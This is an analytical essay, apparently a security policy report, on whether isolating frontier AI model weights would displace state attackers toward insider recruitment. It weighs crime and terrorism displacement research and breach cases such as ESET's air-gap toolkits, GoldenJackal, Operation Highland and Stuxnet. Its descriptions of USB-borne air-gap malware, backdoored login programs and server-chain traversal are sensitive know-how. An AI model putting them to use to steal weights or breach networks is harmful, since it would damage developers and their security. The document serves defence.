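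Just Security's *Intelligence Reimagined* concludes that American intelligence services' need for insiders who cooperate with cyber operations "will only grow". Once a network is hardened or disconnected, it is difficult to get tools in and information out from a distance.

Economists call two things substitutes if making one harder to get increases the use of the other, and complements if it reduces the use of the other. A purely remote attack and a helper-assisted attack are substitutes, since blocking one makes the other more attractive. Within the assisted attack, the malicious software and the helper are complements, because neither works alone.

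This gives the developer some influence over whom the state recruits. Suppose a cap on outgoing data reduces the assisted operation's chance of success from 25% to 6%. The operation would then lose 10 on average, and the state would have no use for the technician who was going to carry the software in. It would instead recruit someone who could take the weights out by hand, with a 15% chance of success.

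*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found strong evidence that terrorists' methods of attack include both substitutes and complements. For example, metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, while other kinds of attack increased. So we cannot tell from theory alone whether closing one route will increase the use of another.

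### Making the human route fail

In the example, a two-person rule lowers the human route's chance of success from 15% to 5%. If success is worth 1,000 to the state, the route then has an expected loss of 10, so the state has no reason to use it. The example understates the rule's effect because it leaves out the extra cost and risk of recruiting a second person.

The rule may not stop the assisted operation, because a technician can bring in an infected part without reading the weights, which is the step that needs approval. Escorts, inspection and the data cap would have to push the operation's chance of success below 7% to make it unprofitable.

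Deterring a state from attacking can cost more than a developer wants to spend. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) modelled a defender who commits to a level of protection before the attacker decides how hard to search for a weakness. They distinguish the cheapest defence that deters an attack from the defence that is best value for the defender. Their model covers attacks on deployed AI systems, where the defender can spend money on finding flaws early or repairing them quickly.

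In their simulations, faster repair can shorten a break-in without making one less likely. This helps little if the attacker has already copied the weights, but if a cap on outbound data stretches the transfer over months, ending the intrusion sooner can prevent the theft.

Keeping secret who has access would help too. *Managing the weakest link*, by Laszka, Johnson and colleagues, models a bribery game in which a manager must share a secret with a team, and an adversary tries to learn it by bribing one potential member. The adversary knows roughly how bribable each person is but not whom the manager has chosen.

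If 20 researchers look equally promising to a state but only five can reach the weights, a recruiter who picks at random wastes three quarters of all approaches, and the human route's chance of success falls from 15% to just under 4%. Concealing who has access would then work about as well as the two-person rule, but it would be hard to do at a company where job titles and published papers reveal who does what.

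The example also assumes that a failed operation gives the attacker nothing. Sandler and Arce point out that a fanatical group may gain from a failed attack through publicity or martyrdom, which makes it harder to deter. A state that fails to steal the weights could still gain know-how, because an employee who never reaches the files can explain how the company trains its models. If that knowledge is worth 50 to the state, the human route returns 40 even under the two-person rule. The company would still see attempts to recruit its staff, even though the rule had made it no longer worthwhile to steal the weights through them.

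A state attacker has fewer routes to switch to when one defence covers several of them. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) distinguishes protection for a single site from measures such as intelligence and border defence, which can protect every site. Counter-espionage is a measure of the second kind, because it makes it harder to bribe an employee, place a contractor or find a helper.

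### Budgets, agencies and time

In the example, a state can pay for every operation that returns more than it costs. A service with a fixed budget must cut something else to fund a new operation. Cancelling one remote operation frees 20, which covers only a third of the cost of a human one.

Isolation could even reduce recruitment. Suppose a service has 140 to spend and insists on keeping access to the company's ordinary office network, which it wants for other reasons. If that access costs 20, the service can also afford two human operations. If the company tightens security everywhere and raises the cost of access to 80, the service can afford only one.

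Money and staff may not move between hacking and recruiting at all. Crosston and Valli (2017), in *An Intelligence Civil War*, portray human and technical collection as rival camps, although they consider both valuable parts of the same enterprise. A hacking unit that loses its access to one company could easily target another before handing its budget to a rival service.

The recruiters also have to know what to look for. Mulligan argues that American case officers receive too little guidance about AI to recognise useful information when they hear it. If other countries' services have the same problem, their recruiters will be slow to take over from the hackers. This should matter less for RAND's top tier, where a single operation already includes both recruiters and hackers.

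Recruitment also takes time. Officers must spot, assess, develop and recruit a candidate, then manage them securely. If this took three years and a model's value halved every year, weights worth 1,000 at the start would be worth 125 at the end. The expected gain would be about 19, for an operation that cost 60.

A state would therefore do better to recruit someone who will have access to whatever the company builds next than to recruit for one particular model. The Just Security essay describes an agent in place as the most prized kind of source, because the agent can keep supplying fresh information and take new instructions. A state that thinks this way has good reason to start recruiting long before any developer closes its network.

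Volunteers can shorten recruitment. According to Mulligan, many of the most valuable agents approached an intelligence service themselves. He also thinks that many potential sources in AI have mixed feelings about their work, which gives a recruiter something to appeal to besides money. So any increase in human operations in the first months after isolation would more likely come from volunteers and existing agents than from people recruited in response.

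### What happens when the prize is enormous

The most capable states might value frontier weights far above 1,000. At a value of 10,000, every route in the table is worth attempting on its own, including a remote attack on the isolated network and a human operation under the two-person rule. Isolation and the two-person rule don't deter such a state, although both still reduce its chance of success.

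But a state that wants the weights this badly should have been recruiting before isolation. If it can repeat human operations at a constant cost, isolation raises the number worth running from 18 to 20, or 11%. At a value of 1,000, the number rose from four to six, or 50%. So isolation may cause the smallest proportional increase in human operations among the attackers that developers fear most.

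Research on hijacking offers some support for treating committed attackers separately. *Testing a rational choice model* found that policy changes significantly affected the likelihood of hijackings by non-terrorists, but found no such effect for terrorists. States differ from terrorists in having embassies, trade and other operations to protect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that all attackers respond equally to deterrents.

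### Attackers adapt, and insiders have their own plans

The example treats each success rate as fixed, when attackers can improve. Bono's model captures this with a formula that is easiest to read as odds:

odds of a breach = starting odds × attacker's improvement ÷ (1 + effective strength of the defence)

If the chance of a breach starts at 30% and the defence has an effective strength of 4, the chance falls to about 8%. If the attacker then becomes 1.5 times as potent and halves the strength of the defence, the chance rises to about 18%. The better the defence, the more the attacker gains from studying how to weaken it. The 2% chance of a breach for remote attacks on isolated weights could therefore rise over time, which would ease some of the pressure on employees.

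Bono also finds that a defender with many systems does far better if warnings from one improve detection on the others. When warnings carry over fully, having more systems to attack no longer gives the attacker an advantage. Bono's subject is cyber attacks, but the idea should also apply to operations with a helper. A developer that checks door records, repair logs and network alerts together has a better chance of noticing such an operation than one whose departments keep them separate.

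Some game theorists treat the insider as a third player with their own aims. Chen, Chen and Hong (2022), in *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, analysed a contest between a defender, a persistent cyber attacker and an insider. They found that malicious insiders leave the defender worse off, but careless ones call for a more active defence. In *BG-FlipIn* (2025), insiders steal or leak part of a resource while the defender and attacker fight for control of it. The model excludes revenge as a motive because it is hard to treat as rational.

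As these games illustrate, an insider theft need not result from a state's decision. If someone steals the weights out of greed and then looks for a buyer, the theft is not evidence of displacement. But because the insider acts independently, the games are little help in predicting when a hacking service would start recruiting.

*Insider threat modeling* (2019) objects more generally that earlier work assumes each side fully knows the other's beliefs and preferences. A developer doesn't know what a foreign state would pay for its weights or how much that state would want to avoid a diplomatic scandal. Analysts can use the model to identify which quantities matter, but they still have to estimate them.

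### What the evidence could show

If states replace hacking with purely human operations, they should leave different traces than if they use people to help them hack.

| What to look for after isolation | People replace hacking | People help with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Whom states approach | Staff who can copy or carry the weights themselves | Technicians, contractors and suppliers who can bring something in |
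| What investigators find | Copied files or drives, with no malicious software | Malicious software, together with signs of physical or insider help |
| Who runs the operations | Recruiters working alone | Recruiters and hackers working together |
| Effect of tighter data caps and code checks in the enclave | Recruitment stays the same or rises | Recruitment falls |
| Effect of better vetting and escorts | Remote attempts stay the same or rise | Malicious software built for the isolated network becomes less common |

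The fourth row is probably the best test, because a developer can tighten technical controls without changing anything about its staff. It is also the hardest to carry out, because few outsiders would know when the controls changed or how many approaches employees had reported.

A study would need to count human operations before and after isolation to show that they had grown. It would also need to compare companies that isolated their weights with similar companies that kept theirs on connected systems. If approaches to staff rose equally in both groups, isolation would probably not be the cause.

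A company that isolates its weights will probably also watch its employees more closely, and will then catch spies it would previously have missed. The value of the weights may be rising too. In the example, an increase from 500 to 600 makes a human operation worth adding even while the network is still open. If the developer closed its network that same month and then discovered a new spy, it could wrongly conclude that the air gap had led the attacker to use one.

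## Measured displacement in crime and terrorism

Criminologists have dealt with this problem of attribution for decades. To tell whether better locks on one housing estate caused a rise in burglary on the estate next door, they count crimes before and after the change in three places: the protected area, a nearby area where displaced burglars would probably go, and a similar area too far away for the locks to affect burglary.

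Invented numbers show how the comparison works:

| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected without new locks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected estate | 100 | 60 | 90 | 30 fewer |
| Estate next door | 50 | 55 | 45 | 10 more |
| Distant estate | 200 | 180 | 180 | None |

Burglary fell by 10% in the distant estate, so researchers would expect a 10% fall in the other two even without new locks. The protected estate had 30 fewer burglaries than expected and its neighbour had 10 more. The increase next door offset a third of the reduction, so the locks prevented 20 burglaries overall. If the neighbouring estate had recorded only 40 burglaries, below the expected 45, that would suggest a diffusion of benefits.

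Researchers can look for a change of method similarly, by comparing ways of committing the crime instead of places. They might count burglaries through back doors and front doors before and after residents reinforce the back doors.

### Does crime simply move?

Making a crime harder to commit usually doesn't displace it to other places, targets or methods, or displaces only part of it. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make a crime harder or riskier to commit. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the places or targets the measures covered.

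Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved to nearby places with the crime prevented, and on average less crime moved than was prevented. Sometimes none seems to have moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes.

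The percentages are only a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the original evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident answer.

Later reviews used meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes across studies instead of counting how many studies found an effect. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 studies of policing aimed at particular places. Crime fell significantly in those places. Changes in the surrounding areas were not statistically significant, but they tended towards a fall in crime there too, known as diffusion of benefits.

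These studies mostly measured displacement to the next few streets, so they could have missed crime that moved further away. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) therefore covered 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, 20 of which were suitable for a meta-analysis. Crime again fell, with no significant overall displacement or diffusion of benefits.

These reviews are good evidence that blocked crime doesn't always move elsewhere. But they mostly measured movement between places, and the people guarding model weights need to know whether an attacker will change method.

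### Why another review found displacement in most studies

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some form of it, which looks much worse than the earlier figure. CREST sorted displacement into six types, five of which also appear in Guerette and Bowers's review. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for model weights.

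| Type | What changes | Guerette and Bowers: observations showing it | CREST: studies showing it | Equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 62 of 272 (23%) | 28 | Attacking another developer |
| Temporal | Time | 11 of 31 (36%) | No count given | Waiting until security relaxes |
| Target | Victim or object | 26 of 80 (33%) | 1 | Stealing know-how instead |
| Tactical | Method | 11 of 49 (22%) | 3 | Recruiting an employee instead of hacking |
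| Functional | Kind of crime | 36 of 140 (26%) | 2 | Sabotaging a model instead of copying it |
| Perpetrator | Offender | Not included | 1 | An employee doing what an outsider used to do |

The gap between 26% and 55% comes largely from what each review counted. Guerette and Bowers counted observations, and one evaluation could supply several. CREST counted whole studies, so a study that checked for five types of displacement and found one was recorded as showing displacement.

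Guerette and Bowers had an average of 5.6 observations per evaluation. If each observation had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, about 80% of evaluations would show it at least once. The true share would probably be lower because observations from the same evaluation are not independent. Still, a majority of evaluations can easily show displacement even when most individual observations show none.

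The reviews also covered different measures. Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police tactics. Half of the 28 studies in which CREST found spatial displacement involved surveillance, mainly police patrols, which offenders can easily avoid by walking a few streets further.

CREST still concluded that diffusion of benefits is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion (91%) found it. That figure may be too high, since researchers may be more inclined to report on diffusion when their data show it. If all 33 were among the 69 displacement studies, and the other 36 would have found no diffusion if they had measured it, the figure would be 43%, below the 55% for displacement.

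### When criminals change their method

Guerette and Bowers found a change of method in 22% of 49 observations, which is the closest figure crime research has for route displacement. Diffusion appeared in 6 of those observations (12%), so for methods, displacement was more common than diffusion.

The 22% is the share of observations in which researchers saw some change of method, however small, not the chance that a state will switch to recruiting insiders. Even if the 49 observations were an independent random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. Few of the evaluations had a design that could reliably measure a change of method.

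A British scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses is one of the better-documented cases of displacement. Burglars who could no longer reach the back began to enter more often through the front or by other routes. This shift took time to appear, so a short study would have missed it. Even so, burglary in the area fell substantially overall. A developer should hope for roughly the same outcome from isolating model weights.

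CREST found three studies in which offenders changed their methods. Two were on measures against burglary, such as stronger doors, and the third was on pirates, who changed tactics after ships and sea lanes became better guarded.

The case most like the problem of isolated weights is classed separately, as a change of perpetrator. After the port of Rotterdam introduced a range of security measures, cocaine smugglers who could no longer get in themselves got help from employees of port companies and government agencies. These employees bypassed security checks for the smugglers or gave them information and access cards.

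This is a single study, and a shift in who took part doesn't show whether more cocaine got through. A corrupt port worker can also help traffickers with one shipment after another, so an insider is of more lasting use to them than to a state that wants a single model. That difference shrinks if the state wants every new model. The Rotterdam case is still a reason not to dismiss the warning about insiders as speculation.

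### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

Terrorists are harder to discourage than most burglars, and economists have measured how terrorists responded when governments blocked one kind of attack. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, the world averaged more than 16 hijackings a quarter. The number immediately fell by almost 11 a quarter and stayed down, according to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003).

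To measure how far other attacks rose in their place, Enders and Sandler combined two statistical tools. A vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, so it allows for the way kidnappings and hijackings normally rise and fall together. Intervention analysis adds a switch for the policy. In simplified form:

attacks of one type this quarter = baseline + influence of recent attacks of all types + policy effect × (0 before the policy, 1 after) + chance variation

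The policy effect is the change that earlier attacks and chance do not explain. Sandler quotes these results for metal detectors:

| Type of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-taking | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

The increases add up to more than the fall in hijackings. The detectors were also associated with fewer threats, so the table does not show the overall change in terrorism. But the new attacks were hardly milder than the old ones. Sandler concluded that terrorists had moved towards attacks that were more harmful to society than the ones the detectors prevented, which criminologists call malign displacement.

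The estimated fall depends on the model. Analysing all the types of attack together gives an estimate of 14, while separate work on the same policy gives almost 11.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley later pooled five studies of tighter airport security. They found about six fewer hijackings and about seven more attacks of other kinds in each period, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime programmes. The combined effect on hijackings and other attacks was not statistically significant.

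These five studies are closer to repeated analyses of one historical change than to five separate tests, so they provide weaker confirmation than their number might suggest. All five examined the security measures of the early 1970s, and four used data from between 1968 and 1988.

Much else changed around the same time. Landes found that the authorities caught every hijacker of an American aircraft from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. *Testing a rational choice model* reports that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. It also reports that successful hijackings close together in time encouraged more, so an early drop could have led to further drops.

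The same work poses a more difficult problem for Enders and Sandler, because it found no significant effect of policy on hijackings by terrorists. If metal detectors mainly stopped fugitives and extortionists, they can't account for many of the extra kidnappings and assassinations. Attack counts can't settle this, because they don't show whether the same groups stopped hijacking and started kidnapping.

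A second test came in October 1976, when the United States strengthened the security of its embassies and missions. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, by Sandler's account, but more diplomats and military personnel were assassinated after leaving the protected compounds. Here too, the evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Of the 28 results that Lum and her colleagues counted on fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats, three showed a fall in terrorism, six showed a rise, and 19 showed no clear change.

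### Protection after September 2001

The United States greatly increased its domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether this had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad and found no support for that hypothesis.

*A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) found, however, that the attacks that did take place abroad became deadlier. The share that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Much of this rise reflects the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Excluding those countries, it was 18 percentage points instead of 41. Wars and changes in terrorist groups make it hard to say how much of the remainder is a response to security. Still, attackers may adapt by making fewer but more serious attempts, which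 would look like progress if only the number of attempts were counted.

Individual plots can show a switch more directly. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey that gave up on the well-defended American embassy in 2003 and attacked a British consulate instead. This is clear evidence of displacement to a different target, but not of displacement to a different route to the same target.

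### From burglars and terrorists to states

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether crime moves depends largely on how motivated the offender is, how familiar the alternatives are, and whether other opportunities are close by. Career criminals are more likely to adapt than people who steal when they see a chance. Most offenders stay with methods they know, because learning new ones takes time and adds risk.

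Unlike a casual burglar, a leading intelligence service can wait for years, may want the weights badly, and already employs people who recruit agents. The low rate of displacement among ordinary criminals therefore probably understates how readily such a service would change its method. The developer has little control over the service's patience, motivation or skills, but it does decide how many people and suppliers can get near the weights.

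Terrorists resemble states more closely because they plan, persist and know several ways to attack. But Enders and Sandler mostly measured substitution between attacks with a similar political effect. A group that wants publicity can get it by seizing either an aircraft or a diplomat. Mueller argues in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* that terrorists have an essentially unlimited number of targets and can switch from a protected one to an unprotected one of roughly equal consequence.

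A state that wants a particular company's best model has no such list. It might accept a rival's model or try to imitate the one it cannot steal, and either choice would resemble the move from hijacking to kidnapping more than recruiting an employee would. So the best-known result in this field suggests a risk of target displacement more than a risk from insiders.

The embassy cases are a closer match, since attackers who could not get into the building waited for people to come out. Sandler gives another example from airports, where hijackers replaced metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. They kept the same target and found another way past the barrier. He gives no figures for how often this happened, so the example shows that route displacement occurs among determined attackers, but not how much to expect.

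Costs also limit how far the terrorism figures apply to weights. The invented developer described earlier faced 90 remote attempts and 10 human-enabled ones, with four expected thefts, and isolation stopped 80 of the remote attempts. If attackers replaced each of those with a human operation at the same one-in-ten success rate, as the roughly one-for-one exchange in the airport studies might suggest, expected thefts would rise to nine. If a human operation cost three times as much as a remote one, the money saved would pay for about 27 more human operations, and expected thefts would be 3.7, only slightly below the original four. Even that result requires attackers to move their whole hacking budget into recruitment and find enough people worth approaching.

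The risk of exposure would discourage states from switching methods more than it discourages terrorists. Terrorists usually want the public to know about an attack, so they don't give up secrecy by moving from hijacking to kidnapping. A state that moves from hacking to recruiting insiders has more to lose from exposure, but neither the crime research nor the terrorism research measures how much this would deter it.

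The crime reviews are the better guide to amateurs and ordinary criminals, and they suggest that many of these attackers would give up or look elsewhere. Whether the most capable states would keep trying by other means is better judged from the terrorism research, which makes some increase in human operations plausible but doesn't establish that the increase would cancel the benefit of isolation.

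Timing could distort measurements of that increase. Sandler reports that after the American air raid on Libya in 1986, terrorists brought forward attacks they had planned for later, and a lull could follow while they rebuilt their resources. A state that learned a developer was about to close its network might likewise rush its remote attempts. Comparing the periods just before and just after the closure would then exaggerate the fall in hacking. A study that stopped after a few months would also miss agents who took years to recruit.

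The larger obstacle is that successful recruitment of insiders goes unrecorded, whereas police count burglaries and newspapers report hijackings. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that crime studies may miss offenders who switch to crimes that are harder to detect. Moving from hacking to recruiting insiders would be such a switch, so a rise as large as the one Enders and Sandler found could follow isolation without appearing in any public record.

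## Breach reports: how states have entered isolated networks

Hacking leaves more evidence than recruiting does. When intruders put malware on an isolated network, investigators sometimes recover it and work out how it got there. Their reports can show whether the attackers needed a recruited helper, an unwitting one, or none.

What a developer should spend money on depends partly on whether employees help attackers knowingly or unknowingly. Vetting and two-person approval work against employees who mean to help a spy, but they do little to stop an honest engineer from plugging in an infected drive.

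### Seventeen toolkits and the people who carried them

The largest collection of cases comes from the Slovak security company ESET, which compared all the publicly known malware toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks (ESET, 2021). It counted only toolkits that gave the attacker a covert, offline way to communicate with an isolated computer, even if they could only send data out. ESET found 17 over about 15 years. It classed everyone behind them as advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's name for skilled and patient hackers who typically work for a state.

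All 17 toolkits were built for espionage and used USB drives to move data across the air gap. Academic researchers have demonstrated other methods, such as sound and electromagnetic signals, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one. A developer should therefore control its removable drives before guarding against these other methods, although frontier weights might be valuable enough to attract the first such attack.

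In attacks using most of the toolkits, which ESET calls "connected", the person who carried the USB drive to the isolated computer didn't know it was infected. The attackers first hacked an ordinary office computer with internet access, often through a malicious email. Their software then waited for an employee to plug in a USB drive and copied itself onto it. When the employee took the drive to an isolated computer, the software went with it and sent stolen data back the same way.

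The rarer "offline" toolkits involved no internet-connected computer. ESET infers that an operator or collaborator on the ground prepared the drive, ran the software on the isolated computer and collected the results. That person could have been a visiting intelligence officer, a contractor or a recruited employee, and there is no way to tell which from the software.

The toolkits also differed in how they started running on the isolated side. Some exploited a flaw in Windows and needed no action beyond inserting the drive. Others tricked the user into opening a decoy document or an altered installer. Only those that relied on a person deliberately starting a hidden program needed an accomplice at the keyboard.

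Using an unwitting carrier still counts as human-enabled access, because the attack fails if nobody moves the drive. But the state doesn't have to find, persuade or pay anyone, and it has no agent to lose if the operation fails. According to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*, activity from most of the toolkits stopped soon after researchers exposed them, probably because their operators abandoned them. Losing a toolkit is expensive, but far less damaging than having an officer expelled and an agent imprisoned. Unwitting carriers are therefore an attractive first choice for a state that can no longer get in remotely.

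ESET recommends fairly ordinary defences: disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning USB drives before connecting them to an isolated system, and preventing programs from running directly off them. It also suggests handling email in a separate environment, so that a malicious attachment cannot infect the computer where staff prepare the drives. A developer can do all of this without knowing whether its employees are loyal.

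Stealing model weights by this method would be harder than stealing documents. The ProjectSauron toolkit hid stolen data in a concealed part of a USB drive, which infected computers treated as an approved device. *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a description that puts the hidden space at several hundred megabytes. If it held 500 megabytes, stealing a 2-terabyte file would take 4,000 trips, or 400 if the thief could compress the file to a tenth of its size. Larger drives would reduce the number of trips, but most people would notice that a terabyte of their storage was missing.

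### GoldenJackal and the embassy's USB drives

ESET later described two more toolkits, both from a group called GoldenJackal that it could not link to any particular country. The group used the first against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019, and ESET detected GoldenJackal's tools there again in 2021. The group used the second repeatedly against a national government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024.

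According to ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, the group relied heavily on staff habits. An infected drive had to cross the gap four times. It first carried in the malware, probably disguised as a folder so that the user would open it. It then brought out a description of the isolated computer, which the office computer forwarded to the attackers. On the third crossing it took in programs the attackers had chosen for that machine, and on the fourth it brought out stolen files. The user had to click on something only on the first crossing.

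The attackers did not need to enter the embassy, but they relied on its staff to keep using the same drives on both kinds of computer. The embassy could have broken the cycle by using each drive only once or by allowing files to travel only inwards.

Parts of this account are inference. ESET did not recover the component that copied the malware onto drives at the embassy, or the one that copied the files out. It also doesn't know how GoldenJackal first got onto the office computers. The Russian security company Kaspersky had found the group using altered software and malicious documents elsewhere, so it seems likely that the group first got in remotely, but the evidence doesn't rule out an insider.

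ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two toolkits for breaching air-gapped networks in five years, because such networks are much harder to attack than connected ones. GoldenJackal evidently responded to air gaps partly by building better software, but we can't tell from the malware whether it also tried to recruit embassy staff.

The expense seems to keep weaker attackers out. ESET says that only advanced persistent threat groups have developed toolkits of this kind, which fits the crime research on ordinary offenders.

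### Operation Highland: no internet connection, but still a way in

In June 2026, the security company Sygnia published a case it named Operation Highland. Hackers had broken into a part of a large organisation's internal network that had no direct internet connection, without anyone carrying in a drive. Sygnia attributed the breach to Velvet Ant, a hacking group it links to China. The earliest traces of the group's activity dated from 2016.

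*Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the attackers first took over servers that faced the internet, then moved through the organisation's other systems. They sent commands to a compromised web server to open remote sessions on machines in the critical network. Each connection ran between two computers that could already communicate, so the attackers never needed a direct link from the internet to their target.

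To stay inside, the attackers replaced the programs that check users' passwords on Linux computers. Some altered versions accepted a secret password, and others also recorded real users' names and passwords. Investigators found nine variants of one login component. The Hacker News points out that resetting passwords achieves little, because the altered programs can steal the new ones too.

The published accounts mention no insider who was recruited or who unknowingly carried anything. Employees typed their passwords into programs that Velvet Ant had altered, which gave the attackers much of what a corrupt administrator could have sold them, including valid logins. If a state can collect an administrator's password remotely, it has less reason to recruit the administrator.

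The network was segmented rather than disconnected. Its machines could not exchange data directly with the internet, but other servers in the organisation could open sessions on them, and some of those servers could be reached from outside. Organisations usually keep such links because administrators need to manage the machines and other systems need their data. Each link may look safe to the person who approves it, even though the links together form a path from the internet to the most sensitive systems.

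Coverage of the case can blur the distinction between segmentation and air-gapping. Assured (2026) called air-gapping the gold standard for critical infrastructure, then described the victim's network as "supposedly unreachable". *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), from Thailand's national cyber-response team, ThaiCERT, more usefully described the internet-facing systems as stepping stones. Operation Highland is strong evidence that a determined group can defeat segmentation, but it isn't evidence about air gaps, because the victim didn't have one.

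A developer that serves a model to customers has to maintain a similar chain, from the internet to a public server and from there to the machines that hold the weights. The SL5 design avoids such a chain for internal models by disconnecting the outer research network too. If a developer built the enclaves but left its research network online, its setup would be much closer to the network that Velvet Ant broke into.

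The cap on outgoing data would still help such a developer, although an intruder who stayed for ten years could steal the weights even under a limit of 100 kilobits per second. Most models would be obsolete well before then, so the cap mainly needs to prevent theft for the first year or two.

Isolation also made it harder to remove the attackers. According to Mitchell, most machines in the affected network could not download clean software, and a faulty replacement for a login program could have locked administrators out of live systems. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the removal. An AI developer would need to prepare clean copies of its software and test a recovery plan before isolating its network. Otherwise, an intruder could keep copying data while the defenders worked out how to remove them.

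### Stuxnet and the cases compared

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is the usual example of people carrying malware into an isolated network. The versions from 2009 and 2010 logged the computers they infected. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used these logs to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, which Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified as Iranian companies, most of them in industrial automation. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that all the recorded infections began outside the Natanz enrichment plant. The worm therefore probably reached the plant through suppliers who did not know they had it, but the logs don't document that final step, and Symantec called its own scenario of a "willing or unknowing third party" speculation. The claim that a recruited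 helper delivered Stuxnet comes from press reports about an operation in about 2007, before these versions existed. Zetter and Modderkolk's *Revealed* (2019), citing intelligence sources, reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch had delivered the malware on a USB drive. In 2024 de Volkskrant instead identified a Dutch engineer who had installed an infected water pump, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* adds that the engineer may not have known what he was planting.

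The table sorts the cases by the help that the attackers needed.

| Case | Isolation | How the attackers crossed it | Human help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Highland, from 2016 | Segmented network | Chain of compromised servers | None reported | Forensic investigation |
| Most of ESET's 17 toolkits | Air gap | Hacked office computer, then employees' USB drives | Unwitting carriers | Malware analysis |
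| GoldenJackal at the embassy, 2019 | Air gap | Employees' USB drives | Unwitting carriers; first entry unknown | Malware analysis, with some parts inferred |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Industrial systems without internet access | Infected suppliers | Probably unwitting contractors | Infection logs; last step undocumented |
| ESET's offline toolkits | Air gap | Drive prepared by someone on the ground | Operator or collaborator acting knowingly | Inferred from the design |
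| Stuxnet operation, about 2007 | Industrial systems without internet access | USB drive or water pump | Recruited engineer, perhaps unaware of the purpose | Press reports that conflict |

The evidence is weaker for breaches in which people played a more deliberate role. In the best-documented cases, attackers relied on hacked servers or on employees who didn't know they were helping. This may be because states seldom need recruited insiders to enter isolated networks, or because investigators seldom find out about them.

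Recruited and unwitting insiders can also be hard to distinguish. An engineer might knowingly work for an intelligence service but believe that the equipment he is installing is harmless. A developer's vetting could detect his link to the service, and inspecting the equipment might detect the attack even if the vetting failed.

### Why recruited insiders rarely appear

Security companies find break-ins by looking for malware, and ESET's study counted only cases that involved it. An employee who logs in normally, copies files and walks out with them leaves no malware to analyse. All 17 cases in the study therefore involved malware by definition, so they can't show how often states use malware instead of people.

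An invented example shows how badly this could distort the record. Suppose states break into 40 isolated networks, 20 with malware that employees carry in unknowingly and 20 through recruited employees who copy files. Investigators publish half of the malware cases but only one of the 20 insider cases. Insiders then account for one of the 11 known cases, or 9%, although they were responsible for half of all the breaches.

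Even when investigators find malware, they may misjudge the role a person played. An employee who inserts an infected drive by mistake can leave the same traces as one who was paid to insert it. The accounts of Operation Highland mention no insider, and this is stronger evidence that none was involved, because investigators could trace a complete path through connected machines that didn't require an accomplice.

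Leaked documents offer a small check on this bias. Three of the 17 toolkits ESET covers, named Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and Emotional Simian, come from the Vault 7 leak of CIA files, and ESET never found samples of them in use. Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021) lists the first two as offline toolkits, which need someone on site. ProjectSauron is the only offline toolkit it lists that analysts discovered themselves.

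If leaked toolkits are more representative than discovered malware, operations with a knowing helper may be more common than malware reports suggest. But three toolkits from one agency are too few to show how much more common. In other descriptions, Brutal Kangaroo starts from an office computer that the attackers hacked remotely, which would leave only one offline toolkit among the three.

Security companies also see little of what happens inside isolated networks. ESET finds new threats through reports its products send back from customers' computers, and an isolated computer sends none. This lack of reports can hide both malware and insiders, so there have probably been more break-ins than the record shows, whatever the share of each.

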